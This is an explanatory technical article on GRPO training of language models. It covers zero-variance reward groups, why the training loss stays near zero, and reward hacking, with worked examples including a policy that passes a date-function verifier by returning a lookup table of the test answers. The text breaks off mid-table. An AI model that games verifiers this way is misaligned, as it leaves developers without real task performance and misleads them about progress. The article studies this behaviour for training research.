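# Reward hacking and zero-variance groups in reinforcement learning for language models: two failures the loss curve does not show

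## What are reward hacking and zero-variance groups?

Reward hacking and zero-variance groups are two failures of reinforcement learning for language models. In this stage of training, a model writes its own answers, and the scores they receive determine which ones become more likely. In reward hacking, the model earns high scores without doing the task its developers intended. In a zero-variance group, all the model's answers to one prompt receive the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Both occur in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the score comes from an automatic check such as a unit test.

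A model usually reaches this stage after learning to predict text from a large corpus and then to imitate worked examples, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to RLVR on small budgets, distinguishes the later stages by how responses are scored. Preference tuning uses a learned model of preferences, while RLVR uses a program. A program is appealing because it takes little compute to run and gives the same result every time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) notes that rewarding responses that pass such checks has improved models' reasoning in mathematics and coding, but only to the extent that the checks reliably identify correct responses.

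### One training step

Researchers call the model they are training the "policy" because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Sampling from it several times gives several different responses, each called a "rollout". When the model uses tools, a rollout is the whole sequence of actions.

The most common method for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a group of G rollouts for each prompt. An automatic verifier gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the rollout and 0 if it rejects it. The program converts the rewards in each group into advantages, one number per rollout. The optimiser then changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, pushing harder the further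 an advantage is from zero. The updated policy generates the rollouts for the next step.

A group usually has 8 or 16 rollouts, according to Bay and Yearick (2026) in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Wolfe's *GRPO++* cites the open model Olmo 3, which was trained with batches of 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 512 rollouts per batch.

The reason for sampling the same prompt repeatedly is that a reward means little without something to compare it with. A pass on a problem that the policy always solves is no news; a pass on one that it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, gets its point of comparison from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's own average:

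**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Researchers dispute whether to divide by the standard deviation when normalising advantages, since this changes how much weight easy and hard prompts get. Every token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, so a muddled line in an accepted solution is reinforced as much as the sound lines around it.

In a group of eight rollouts where two pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, as they do in any group, because the formula only compares each rollout with the others in its group.

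| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no failures |

The top and bottom rows are zero-variance groups, also called degenerate groups. If all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so all eight advantages are zero. This happens when the verifier rejects everything (an all-fail group) or accepts everything (an all-pass group). Strictly, the formula then gives zero divided by zero, so implementations need a convention for this case. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a study of reward hacking under GRPO, adds a small constant to the denominator and sets the advantage to zero if the denominator is still zero. It also uses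 the unbiased standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and would change the +1.73 above to about +1.62. Small differences like this between published numbers usually reflect only different conventions.

A group has zero variance when all its attempts receive the same reward, which can depend on more than whether they passed. The baseline GRPO runs in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) add task-specific terms to the test result. Attempts that all succeed can therefore still earn different rewards because of their length or how they ended, and the policy can learn from those differences. A group in which every attempt fails gives no update in the same runs. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, neither kind of group gives an update, and the compute used to generate them is wasted. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) lists this waste among GRPO's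 notable limitations.

### Where the reward comes from

A verifier applies a fixed rule. It compares the final answer with a known solution for mathematics, runs tests for code, and may apply a parser for structured output. The rule can accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. For example, code can pass every available test but fail on an input the tests omit, and a checker that compares strings can reject a correct answer because of how the policy wrote it.

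For tasks with no such rule, such as writing a helpful reply, developers long relied on a learned reward model, a network trained on human preferences between answers to give each new answer a single score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind early chat assistants, uses these scores as rewards. The scores are real numbers, so exact ties within a group should be rare. However, the reward model only approximates the preferences it was trained on, and a policy can find answers that the reward model overrates.

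Rubrics are the newer alternative. The developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, or have a model write it, and a language model grades the response against the list. The grader usually answers yes or no on each criterion, and a weighted combination of the answers gives a reward between 0 and 1 (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which applied the method to medicine and science, a rubric had 7 to 20 items. Ten equally weighted criteria allow eleven different scores, compared with two for a pass-or-fail verifier, so ties are less likely but still possible.

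One developer may use several of these. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes rule-based verifiers and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, its developers stopped using conventional reward models and had the policy itself grade rollouts against rubrics.

### The KL penalty

As first published, GRPO's loss includes a KL penalty as well as the term that uses the advantages. The penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token, the training program divides the probability under the reference model by the probability under the policy, subtracts the logarithm of that ratio, and then subtracts 1. The result is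 zero if the two models agree, and about 0.19 if the policy gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. The program multiplies the result by a coefficient, 0.04 in the original experiments, and adds it to the loss.

PPO-style training subtracts the penalty from the reward instead. Because GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, the penalty cannot create differences between the eight equal rewards in a zero-variance group. It can still pull the policy back towards the reference model while the advantages are zero.

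The penalty came from RLHF, where it was meant to stop the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward model, so it is partly an old defence against reward hacking. But it measures distance from the starting model, not correctness, so it penalises a better way of solving problems as much as an equally distant trick. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is turned off entirely in many reasoning runs. Wolfe explains that this is because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

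### Origin and present use of GRPO

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The training sampled 64 answers per question and raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards came from a learned reward model. Using GRPO with verifiers became standard later. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the method through DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, to a paper in *Nature* and to use in other open models.

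By 2026, the name GRPO covers a family of methods. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes successors that change how training collects rollouts or builds the signal from them. Bay and Yearick count GRPO and two of its variants, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, among the most popular methods for training models to reason, and Wolfe says that GRPO trained most open-source reasoning models. DeepSeek used GRPO again for the specialist models that it distilled into DeepSeek-V4. All of this evidence comes from open models, whose developers publish their recipes.

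### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. It compares two reward functions: the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward, which the training actually maximises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite order. Writing J for the reward that a policy earns on average, the condition is

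**J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)**

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although it has done half as much, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because a robot with a lower proxy score can make up only one room by cleaning the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, the only proxies that are never hackable are constant ones and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

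Hackability is a property of the two rewards. It means that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but a given training run may not make that change. Moya and colleagues apply the definition to RLVR, with the verifier's acceptance rate as the proxy and the rate of correct responses as the true reward. They call an accepted but incorrect response a hack, and the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks the hacked share. Suppose a policy at first gives 30% correct responses and 5% hacks, and later gives 20% correct responses and 50% hacks. Acceptance has doubled from 35% to 70% while correctness has fallen by a third, which is reward hacking in the formal sense. If the later policy had instead given 40% correct responses and 30% hacks, acceptance would still have reached 70% and the hacked share would have tripled from 14% to 43%, but correctness would also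 have risen, so the later policy would be better by both rewards.

Everyday usage is looser and would count both cases as reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which can apply to a single rollout. Neither usage requires an intention to cheat. Moya and colleagues' definition covers a wrong program that passes because the tests check too little, as well as one that exploits the tests.

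Suppose a prompt asks for a function that counts the days between two dates. The prompt lists three examples, and the verifier tests the function on those same three. Of eight rollouts, one does the calendar arithmetic correctly, and another just looks up the three expected answers in a table. The other six attempt the arithmetic but mishandle leap years, so they fail the example that spans 29 February. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, as in the worked group above. The lookup table gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the correct function, and the six failed attempts get −0.58 each.

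### Why the two failures belong together

Reward hacking can happen even when the training code works correctly. The verifier ran its tests and reported the results accurately, the formula compared eight rewards, and the optimiser made the accepted rollouts more likely. RLVR maximises the probability of acceptance, and Moya and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish correct responses from hacks. Zero-variance groups can also occur when the code works correctly. Eight equal rewards contain no information about which rollout is better, so a method that learns only from comparison should output zero.

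A developer looking for a bug in the optimiser may therefore find none, and the training loss can look normal in both cases because it reflects the update and not the task. Remedies have to start with checking whether the rewards differ within a group and whether they track the intended task. Both failures can occur in the same group. If all eight rollouts return the lookup table, the verifier accepts them all, every advantage is zero, and the update from that group does not make the table less likely.

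## What does the training loss measure?

In supervised learning, the loss measures prediction error. The model predicts each next token in a fixed collection of texts, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 for that token, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Because the texts do not change, a lower loss means the model predicts them better. Developers can also compute the loss on held-out texts to see whether the improvement carries over.

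Reinforcement learning has no fixed texts to predict, because the policy's rollouts change with every update. Training should raise the average reward, but the software cannot differentiate that directly, because a verifier that returns 0 or 1 provides no useful gradient. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which use an identity that Lambert derives in his book: the gradient of the average reward equals the average, over sampled rollouts, of each rollout's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The software can differentiate the log-probability because the policy computes it.

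Deep-learning libraries take a number to minimise and work out its gradient automatically. Programmers therefore write an expression that has the gradient they want and give it to the library as the "loss". Lambert's simplest version is minus the average of advantage times log-probability.

A different loss expression can change the policy in exactly the same way as Lambert's and still give a different value. Suppose a group has two rollouts, a pass with an advantage of +1 and a log-probability of −50, and a failure with an advantage of −1 and a log-probability of −80. Lambert's expression gives a loss of −(−50 + 80)/2 = −15. A programmer could instead replace each log-probability with a ratio, the rollout's probability divided by a frozen copy of the same number. Both ratios equal 1, so the loss is −(1 − 1)/2 = 0, but the gradient is the same as that of Lambert's expression.

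### Why GRPO's loss starts at zero

GRPO uses the ratio version, one token at a time. For a group of G rollouts, the original loss is

**loss = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ (ρᵢₜ Aᵢ − β KLᵢₜ)**

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The full formula also clips this ratio, but the clipping makes no difference yet.

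At the first update after sampling, the current policy is still the one that generated the rollouts, so every ratio is . Each rollout then contributes Aᵢ, its advantage averaged over its Tᵢ tokens. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the loss is β times the average KL estimate, or zero if there is no KL penalty.

The gradient does not cancel in the same way. When ρ is 1, the gradient of ρ equals the gradient of the token's log-probability, which differs from token to token. The advantages therefore multiply different gradients, and the products normally do not sum to zero.

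An example with one parameter shows how much a training step can change a policy when the loss is zero. Suppose the policy can give only two responses, a correct one with probability 0.25 and a wrong one with probability 0.75, and its parameter is the log-odds of the correct one. In a group of eight with two passes and six failures, each pass has an advantage of +1.732 and each failure has an advantage of −0.577. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the parameter is 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for the wrong one. The loss is zero, but its gradient is −(2 × 1.732 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.577 × 0.25)/8 = −0.433. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of the correct response from 25% to 34%.

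### The zero loss in TRL

This behaviour regularly puzzles users of TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. In May 2025, a user who was training a model to write hints for a database's query planner posted a log to the company's forum under the title *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. The loss was 0.0 on all 48 lines of the log, although the rewards varied within groups and the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. The average loss in the final summary was 0.0000217. The user asked whether the model had been trained at all.

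A reply in the thread, which credits a TRL maintainer's comment on GitHub, explained that the advantages cancel and leave only the KL term. The reply multiplied the last KL value in the log, 0.00055, by TRL's default coefficient at the time, 0.04, and got 0.000022. The loss in the summary is an average over the whole run, so the average KL is a better test. The 48 KL values average 0.000542, and multiplying by 0.04 gives 0.0000217, which matches the reported loss to three significant figures. The individual lines show zeros, as they would if losses this small were rounded to four decimal places.

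In a healthy run, the loss tends to rise later for the same reason. The KL term is zero when training starts and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. *Why Does GRPO Loss Start at Zero and Grow During OpenR1 Training?* (Baobao Algorithm Notes) reproduces the line of TRL's code that preserves the gradient while the loss is zero. The code subtracts a frozen copy of each log-probability from the original and takes the exponential, which always gives 1 but still has a gradient.

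TRL's documentation, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, gives the same formula, with a denominator that the software treats as a constant. Since these users asked their questions, however, TRL has changed its defaults to set β to zero, which removes the KL term, and to average the loss over tokens instead of rollouts. A new user with default settings may therefore see a nonzero loss that has nothing to do with KL.

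### What moves the value

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes make several updates on the same batch. After the first update, the current policy differs from the one that generated the rollouts, and the ratios move away from 1. In the one-parameter example, the probability of the correct response rose from 25% to 34%, so its ratio is now 1.36, and the ratio of the wrong response is 0.88. The loss on the same eight rollouts has fallen from 0 to −0.21. If the program then samples a fresh batch, the loss returns to 0, although the policy has not changed.

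Clipping also changes the loss. With the usual limit of 0.2, GRPO counts a ratio of 1.36 as 1.2 when the advantage is positive, so the loss in the example is −0.14 instead of −0.21. The two correct responses stop contributing to the gradient, because making them more likely no longer changes the clipped value. Lambert points out in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course that clipping can happen even when the program goes through each batch only once. If it splits the batch into smaller parts and updates after each, the later parts already have ratios other than 1.

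Many programs also generate rollouts with separate, faster software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* describes one cause, a generator that works in a 16-bit number format while the trainer uses another. TRL corrects for this by weighting the rollouts, and by default it discards any rollout whose probability ratio between the two programs is above 3. When some rollouts count less than others, the advantages no longer cancel exactly.

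Response length can have a much larger effect. The original formula divides each rollout's sum by that rollout's length, so every rollout counts equally. Token averaging, which the GRPO variant DAPO introduced, sums over the tokens of all rollouts and divides by the total number of tokens, so longer rollouts count for more. Suppose the two passes have 100 tokens each and the six failures have 300 each. The passes contribute 200 × 1.732 = 346 and the failures contribute 1,800 × −0.577 = −1,039. Dividing the sum by 2,000 tokens and changing the sign gives a loss of about +0.35.

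If the long rollouts passed and the short ones failed, the loss would be −0.58, although the policy solves the problem equally often in both cases. The table also includes Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, here 1,000 tokens per rollout. Dr. GRPO normally also skips dividing by the standard deviation, but the table uses the same advantages throughout.

| Method of averaging | Passes 100 tokens, failures 300 | Passes 300 tokens, failures 100 |
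|---|---|---|
| By rollout (original GRPO) | 0 | 0 |
| By token (DAPO) | +0.35 | −0.58 |
| By a constant (Dr. GRPO) | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The forum user avoided this effect by accident, because their version of TRL averaged over the tokens on each device and each device handled one rollout at a time. Hugging Face notes that the result in this case is equivalent to the original formula.

The original formula has a length bias that the zeros in the first row do not reveal, because the loss is zero with or without it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, found that the formula makes responses artificially longer, especially incorrect ones. A failure's negative advantage is divided among all its tokens, so each token in a 300-token failure is penalized a third as much as each token in a 100-token failure.

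### Three runs with the same loss

Three hypothetical training runs are at the first update after sampling. Each has groups of eight responses, all of equal length, with an average reward of 0.25 and no KL term. In the learning run, each group has two correct programs and six failures. In the hacking run, each group also has six failures, but the other two responses are lookup tables that the verifier accepts. In the unanimous run, all eight responses pass in a quarter of the groups, and all eight fail in the rest.

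| Run | Mean reward | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.25 | 0 | above 0 |
| Hacking | 0.25 | 0 | above 0 |
| Unanimous | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient norm identifies the unanimous run. Every advantage in that run is zero, so each log-probability gradient is multiplied by zero and the norm is zero. With a KL term, the norm would usually be small instead of zero, which makes the case harder to recognise. The share of zero-variance groups is a more direct measure.

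The learning run and the hacking run have the same rewards and therefore the same advantages. Their gradients point in different directions, since one makes correct programs more likely and the other makes lookup tables more likely, but the gradient norm measures only size. The two norms may differ, but neither size is typical of learning or hacking. The mean reward will probably rise in both runs over the following steps, and no statistic that uses only the rewards can distinguish the runs while the verifier returns the same rewards for both.

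If the responses had unequal lengths and the loss were averaged over tokens, the learning and hacking runs in the table would usually have a nonzero loss, while the unanimous run would stay at exactly zero. The loss still could not be used to tell learning from hacking.

Von Csefalvay (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from practice in *The post-training instrument cluster*. He advises developers not to interpret the trend of GRPO's loss, and warns that the mean reward can rise steadily while the model gets worse at its task. One of his reasons is that the loss falls when all the responses become similarly mediocre, because smaller advantages mean a smaller loss. This does not fit the formula, because the advantages cancel out at the first update whatever their size. Dividing by the standard deviation also scales them back up as long as the rewards differ at all, apart from the effect of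 the small constant that many programs add to the denominator.

### What the loss is good for

Von Csefalvay makes an exception for sudden jumps in the loss, which are worth investigating. The most serious is a loss value of NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid operation such as zero divided by zero. Lambert lists zero-variance groups as a possible cause if the program has no safeguard for them. One NaN can spread through the gradient to all the policy's parameters. TRL's default settings filter NaN and infinite values out of the logged loss, so a developer should also check the gradient norm.

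The loss can spike when a token from a failed rollout becomes much more likely, because GRPO's clipping does not limit how much the loss can rise in this case. It does limit how much the loss can fall when a token from a successful rollout becomes more likely. If a token from a failed rollout has become 50 times as likely (a probability ratio of 50) and its advantage is −0.58, it alone contributes 29 before averaging. TRL has an optional upper limit for such tokens, which is off by default. PyTorch's documentation for its GRPO implementation recommends tracking how unequal the probability ratios are across a batch. A sudden change in this measure usually means a very large update or a configuration fault, such as running the model in training mode for one calculation and evaluation mode for another.

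If the loss includes a KL term, a sustained rise in the loss can mean that the policy is moving away from the reference model too quickly. The KL estimate rises most sharply when a token that is likely under the reference model becomes very unlikely under the policy. If the policy gives a token a thousandth of its reference probability, the estimate for that token is 1,000 − 6.9 − 1, or about 992, which adds about 40 to the loss when the coefficient β is 0.04. A token that has become a thousand times more likely adds only 0.24. Lambert advises that KL should rise gradually and not explode. KL is easier to see when plotted separately from the loss, but TRL records it only when β is not zero, so a run with the current defaults has neither a KL term in the loss nor a separate record of KL.

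Other faults leave the loss looking ordinary. Lambert describes programs that mistakenly include the prompt's tokens in the loss, and others that reuse old log-probabilities as if they were current. Reusing old log-probabilities keeps the ratios near 1 and prevents clipping. A run that makes one update per batch also has ratios of 1, so ratios near 1 don't always indicate a fault. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter on longer training runs, tracks the loss together with average reward, response length and accuracy on an external evaluation.

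PPO has one loss that does measure error, the value loss. PPO trains a critic to predict the reward that will follow each token, and the value loss is based on the squared difference between this prediction and an estimate computed from the rewards actually received. Lambert says that this loss should decrease, and that the critic is not learning if it doesn't. But the critic learns to predict whatever reward the verifier gives. If the policy submits lookup tables and the verifier always accepts them, the critic can predict a reward of 1 every time with an error close to zero.

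## Why does a group with identical rewards teach nothing, and how often does it occur?

If all G rewards in a group equal the same number c, the group mean is also c and every advantage is zero. The reward-driven gradient sums each rollout's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, so it is also zero. This is true for any c, whether the group has eight rewards of 1, eight of 0 or eight rubric scores of 0.7. Averaging the loss by token instead of by rollout only changes the weights on these zero terms, and clipping only limits a ratio that is then multiplied by zero.

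Eight failures suggest that the prompt is hard for the policy, but GRPO cannot use this information because it compares each reward with the mean of the same eight. In PPO, if the critic had predicted a reward of 0.3 for the prompt, each failure would have an advantage of about −0.3, and the update would push the policy to make all eight less likely.

### What remains of the update

If the loss includes a KL penalty, a zero-variance group still produces a gradient, because the penalty does not depend on the rewards. In the previous section's example with two possible responses, the first update raised the probability of the correct one from 25% to 34%. If all eight rollouts in the next group are correct, the rewards contribute a gradient of zero. The KL term, with a coefficient of 0.04, contributes a gradient of 0.007, which makes the correct response less likely because the reference model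 gives it only 25%. This is about a sixtieth of the 0.433 that the rewards contributed in the first update, so a single zero-variance group moves the policy only slightly back towards the reference.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on such problems. The researchers sampled 512 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, and selected 190 problems from MATH on which the responses either all passed or all failed. They compared GRPO training on these problems with training on MATH, using groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001. On the 190 problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. The researchers conclude that zero-variance problems mainly keep the policy close to the reference model and do not make it more capable.

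The average advantage, one of the quantities they tracked, is a weak test because the advantages in a mixed group also average zero unless longer rollouts count for more. A run on these problems alone also starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the KL term has almost nothing to undo. The KL term should matter more in ordinary training, where other prompts move the policy away from the reference and zero-variance groups only pull it back. Without a KL penalty, a zero-variance group contributes no gradient, although weight decay or momentum from earlier steps may still move the parameters slightly.

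### How the split between passes and failures sets the update

The zero update from identical rewards is one end of a scale, and Bay and Yearick derive the update for any group with pass-or-fail rewards. If k of the G rollouts pass, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Each pass has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), and each failure has an advantage of −k/(Gσ).

Call the gradient of a rollout's log-probability its score. The k passes together contribute k(G − k)/(Gσ) times their average score. The G − k failures contribute the same amount times their own average score, with a minus sign. GRPO divides the total by G, which leaves a common factor of k(G − k)/(G²σ). Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², this factor is just σ:

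**update = σ × (average score of the passes − average score of the failures)**

The example in the previous section confirms this. Two of the eight responses passed, so σ is 0.433. The score was 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for the wrong one, a difference of 1, so the update is 0.433. The rollout-by-rollout calculation in that section gave a gradient of the same size.

Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so its factor is σ² instead of GRPO's σ. DAPO keeps GRPO's factor but discards the groups where it is zero and samples other prompts to fill the batch.

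| Passes out of 8 | Factor in GRPO and DAPO | Factor in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 (DAPO discards the group) | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Under GRPO, a group with one pass among eight rollouts has a factor of 0.331, about two thirds of the factor for an even split. Without that one pass, the factor is zero, so there is no gradual warning as a prompt becomes too hard for the model.

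Bay and Yearick describe σ as exactly the size of the update, which is true in the one-parameter case because the difference between the average scores is always 1. In a language model, that difference is a vector whose length depends on the passing and failing rollouts, so σ is better read as a multiplier on that length. The derivation also leaves out clipping, the KL term and any weighting by rollout length.

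Over many groups, dividing by σ changes what training maximises. Let p be the probability that the policy passes a given prompt. With very large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the average of p over the prompts, while GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. An extra percentage point in p therefore raises GRPO's objective more than twice as much on a very hard or very easy prompt as on a medium one.

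Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. In the large-group limit, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% account for 24.7% of the total gradient under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The difference shrinks because the problems to which GRPO gives extra weight are also the most likely to produce zero-variance groups.

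### How many rollouts a prompt needs

A small group gives a weaker average update than a very large one. Bay and Yearick express this as the fraction of the large-group GRPO update that groups of size G achieve on average, again for a policy with one parameter. To come within a fraction ε of the large-group update, the group needs roughly

**G ≥ 1 / (8 ε p(1 − p))**

For a prompt that the policy passes half the time, reaching 95% takes 10 rollouts by this formula and 11 by exact calculation. For a prompt that it passes 5% of the time, the formula gives 53 and the exact answer is 69. The formula underestimates the rollouts needed for hard prompts because it neglects zero-variance groups.

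Groups with identical rewards account for the whole shortfall on the hard prompt. With eight rollouts and p = 0.05, the average update is 54% of the large-group value. About a third of the groups are mixed, and their σ averages 0.35, well above the large-group value of 0.22, but the other two thirds contribute zero.

Dr. GRPO behaves differently. Bay and Yearick prove that subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other rollouts, which is an unbiased baseline. With groups of eight, Dr. GRPO's average update is therefore seven eighths of the true gradient for every prompt, however often its groups have zero variance. Adjusting the learning rate can correct for this constant factor. The remaining problems are noise, because a few mixed groups have to supply the entire update, and wasted compute, because the program still generates the zero-variance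 groups. If the policy never passes the prompt, no mixed group appears and the average update is zero under either method.

### The probability of a zero-variance group

The policy samples its rollouts independently, so all G pass with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a zero-variance group is the sum:

**P(zero variance) = p^G + (1 − p)^G**

| Pass probability p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
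|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |

Larger groups help most with prompts of middling difficulty, where groups with identical rewards are already least common. At a success rate of p = 0.05, doubling the group size from 8 to 16 still leaves 44% of groups without a signal.

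A developer who knows only the policy's average pass rate will usually underestimate how often zero-variance groups occur. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.1. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives a rate of 0.8% with groups of eight. The true rate is 43%, because that is the rate in each half.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, show that the error always goes in this direction. The second derivative of p^G + (1 − p)^G is G(G − 1)(p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)), which is never negative, so the curve bends upwards everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the function's average across prompts is therefore at least its value at the average p, with equality only if every prompt has the same p. For groups of two, the gap is exactly twice the variance of p across prompts.

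Nie and colleagues illustrate the gap with pairs of rollouts from the start of a training run. The average pass rate was 32.5%, which predicts 56% zero-variance pairs, but they report 90%. That figure looks too high. They give 57.5% of prompts a pass probability of exactly 0 and 22.5% a probability of exactly 1, which is what results from estimating each probability from only two rollouts. In that case, 57.5% + 22.5% = 80% of the pairs actually agreed, which is still well above 56%.

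### Measured rates

The highest rate comes from the same work, in which Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K with groups of four. Of the 800 groups logged in one 200-step run, 69.25% had zero variance (54.75% all-fail and 14.50% all-pass). The formula gives 32% if the model has the same 25% pass rate on every problem, and 25% was roughly its accuracy before training.

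GSM8K should not be that hard for such a model, and another of their measurements suggests it wasn't. The untrained model scored 25.5% on the full test set when it always chose the most likely token, but 81.4% on 200 test questions when it sampled responses of up to 512 tokens. Training cut responses off at 256 tokens, and the answer checker used in evaluation looked for the answer after four hash signs. Many of the all-fail groups may therefore have contained responses with sound arithmetic that were too long or in the wrong format. Nie and colleagues do not test this, and the 69% rate comes from a single run, so it is a poor guide to what other developers should expect.

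Big-Math's success rates come from 64 responses per problem by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to each problem and find that 44% of groups of eight would have zero variance. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded responses gives 43%, so the formula fits well. The rate is 59% for groups of four and still 17% for groups of 64. No training took place, so these figures describe the groups that one fixed model would produce at the first step.

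Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems irreducible, meaning that no group size would help, because the model solved them either 0 or 64 times out of 64. But 64 attempts are too few to show this. If the model's true pass rate on a problem is 1%, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, yet a large enough group would sometimes include a pass.

In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the widest set of training runs. They trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 MATH problems with groups of eight, a sampling temperature of 1 and no KL penalty. The share of groups with zero variance ranged from 28% for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. For a seventh model, trained to write short Python programs, it was 41.2%.

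| Source | Model and problems | G | Zero variance | All-fail | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 4 | 69% | 55% | 15% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B, Big-Math (no training) | 8 | 44% | not given | not given |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 8 | 45% | not given | not given |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 8 | 40% | 25% | 15% |
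| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, MATH | 8 | 28% | not given | not given |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python tasks | 8 | 41% | not given | not given |

The 40% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is far higher than the formula predicts. He and colleagues chose the 500 problems because this same model solved them 30% to 50% of the time, and at those pass rates only 1% to 6% of groups of eight should have zero variance. As the policy improved, some problems would have become easy enough to give all-pass groups, but improvement cannot explain why every attempt failed in a quarter of all groups. They may have measured difficulty under different conditions from those in training, such as a different prompt or length limit. Whatever the reason, choosing problems of medium difficulty beforehand did not keep the rate low.

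### Causes, and which of them matter

A group's rewards can be identical because the policy has mastered the task, because the policy cannot solve the prompt, or because the verifier is broken.

| Cause | Rewards | What it means |
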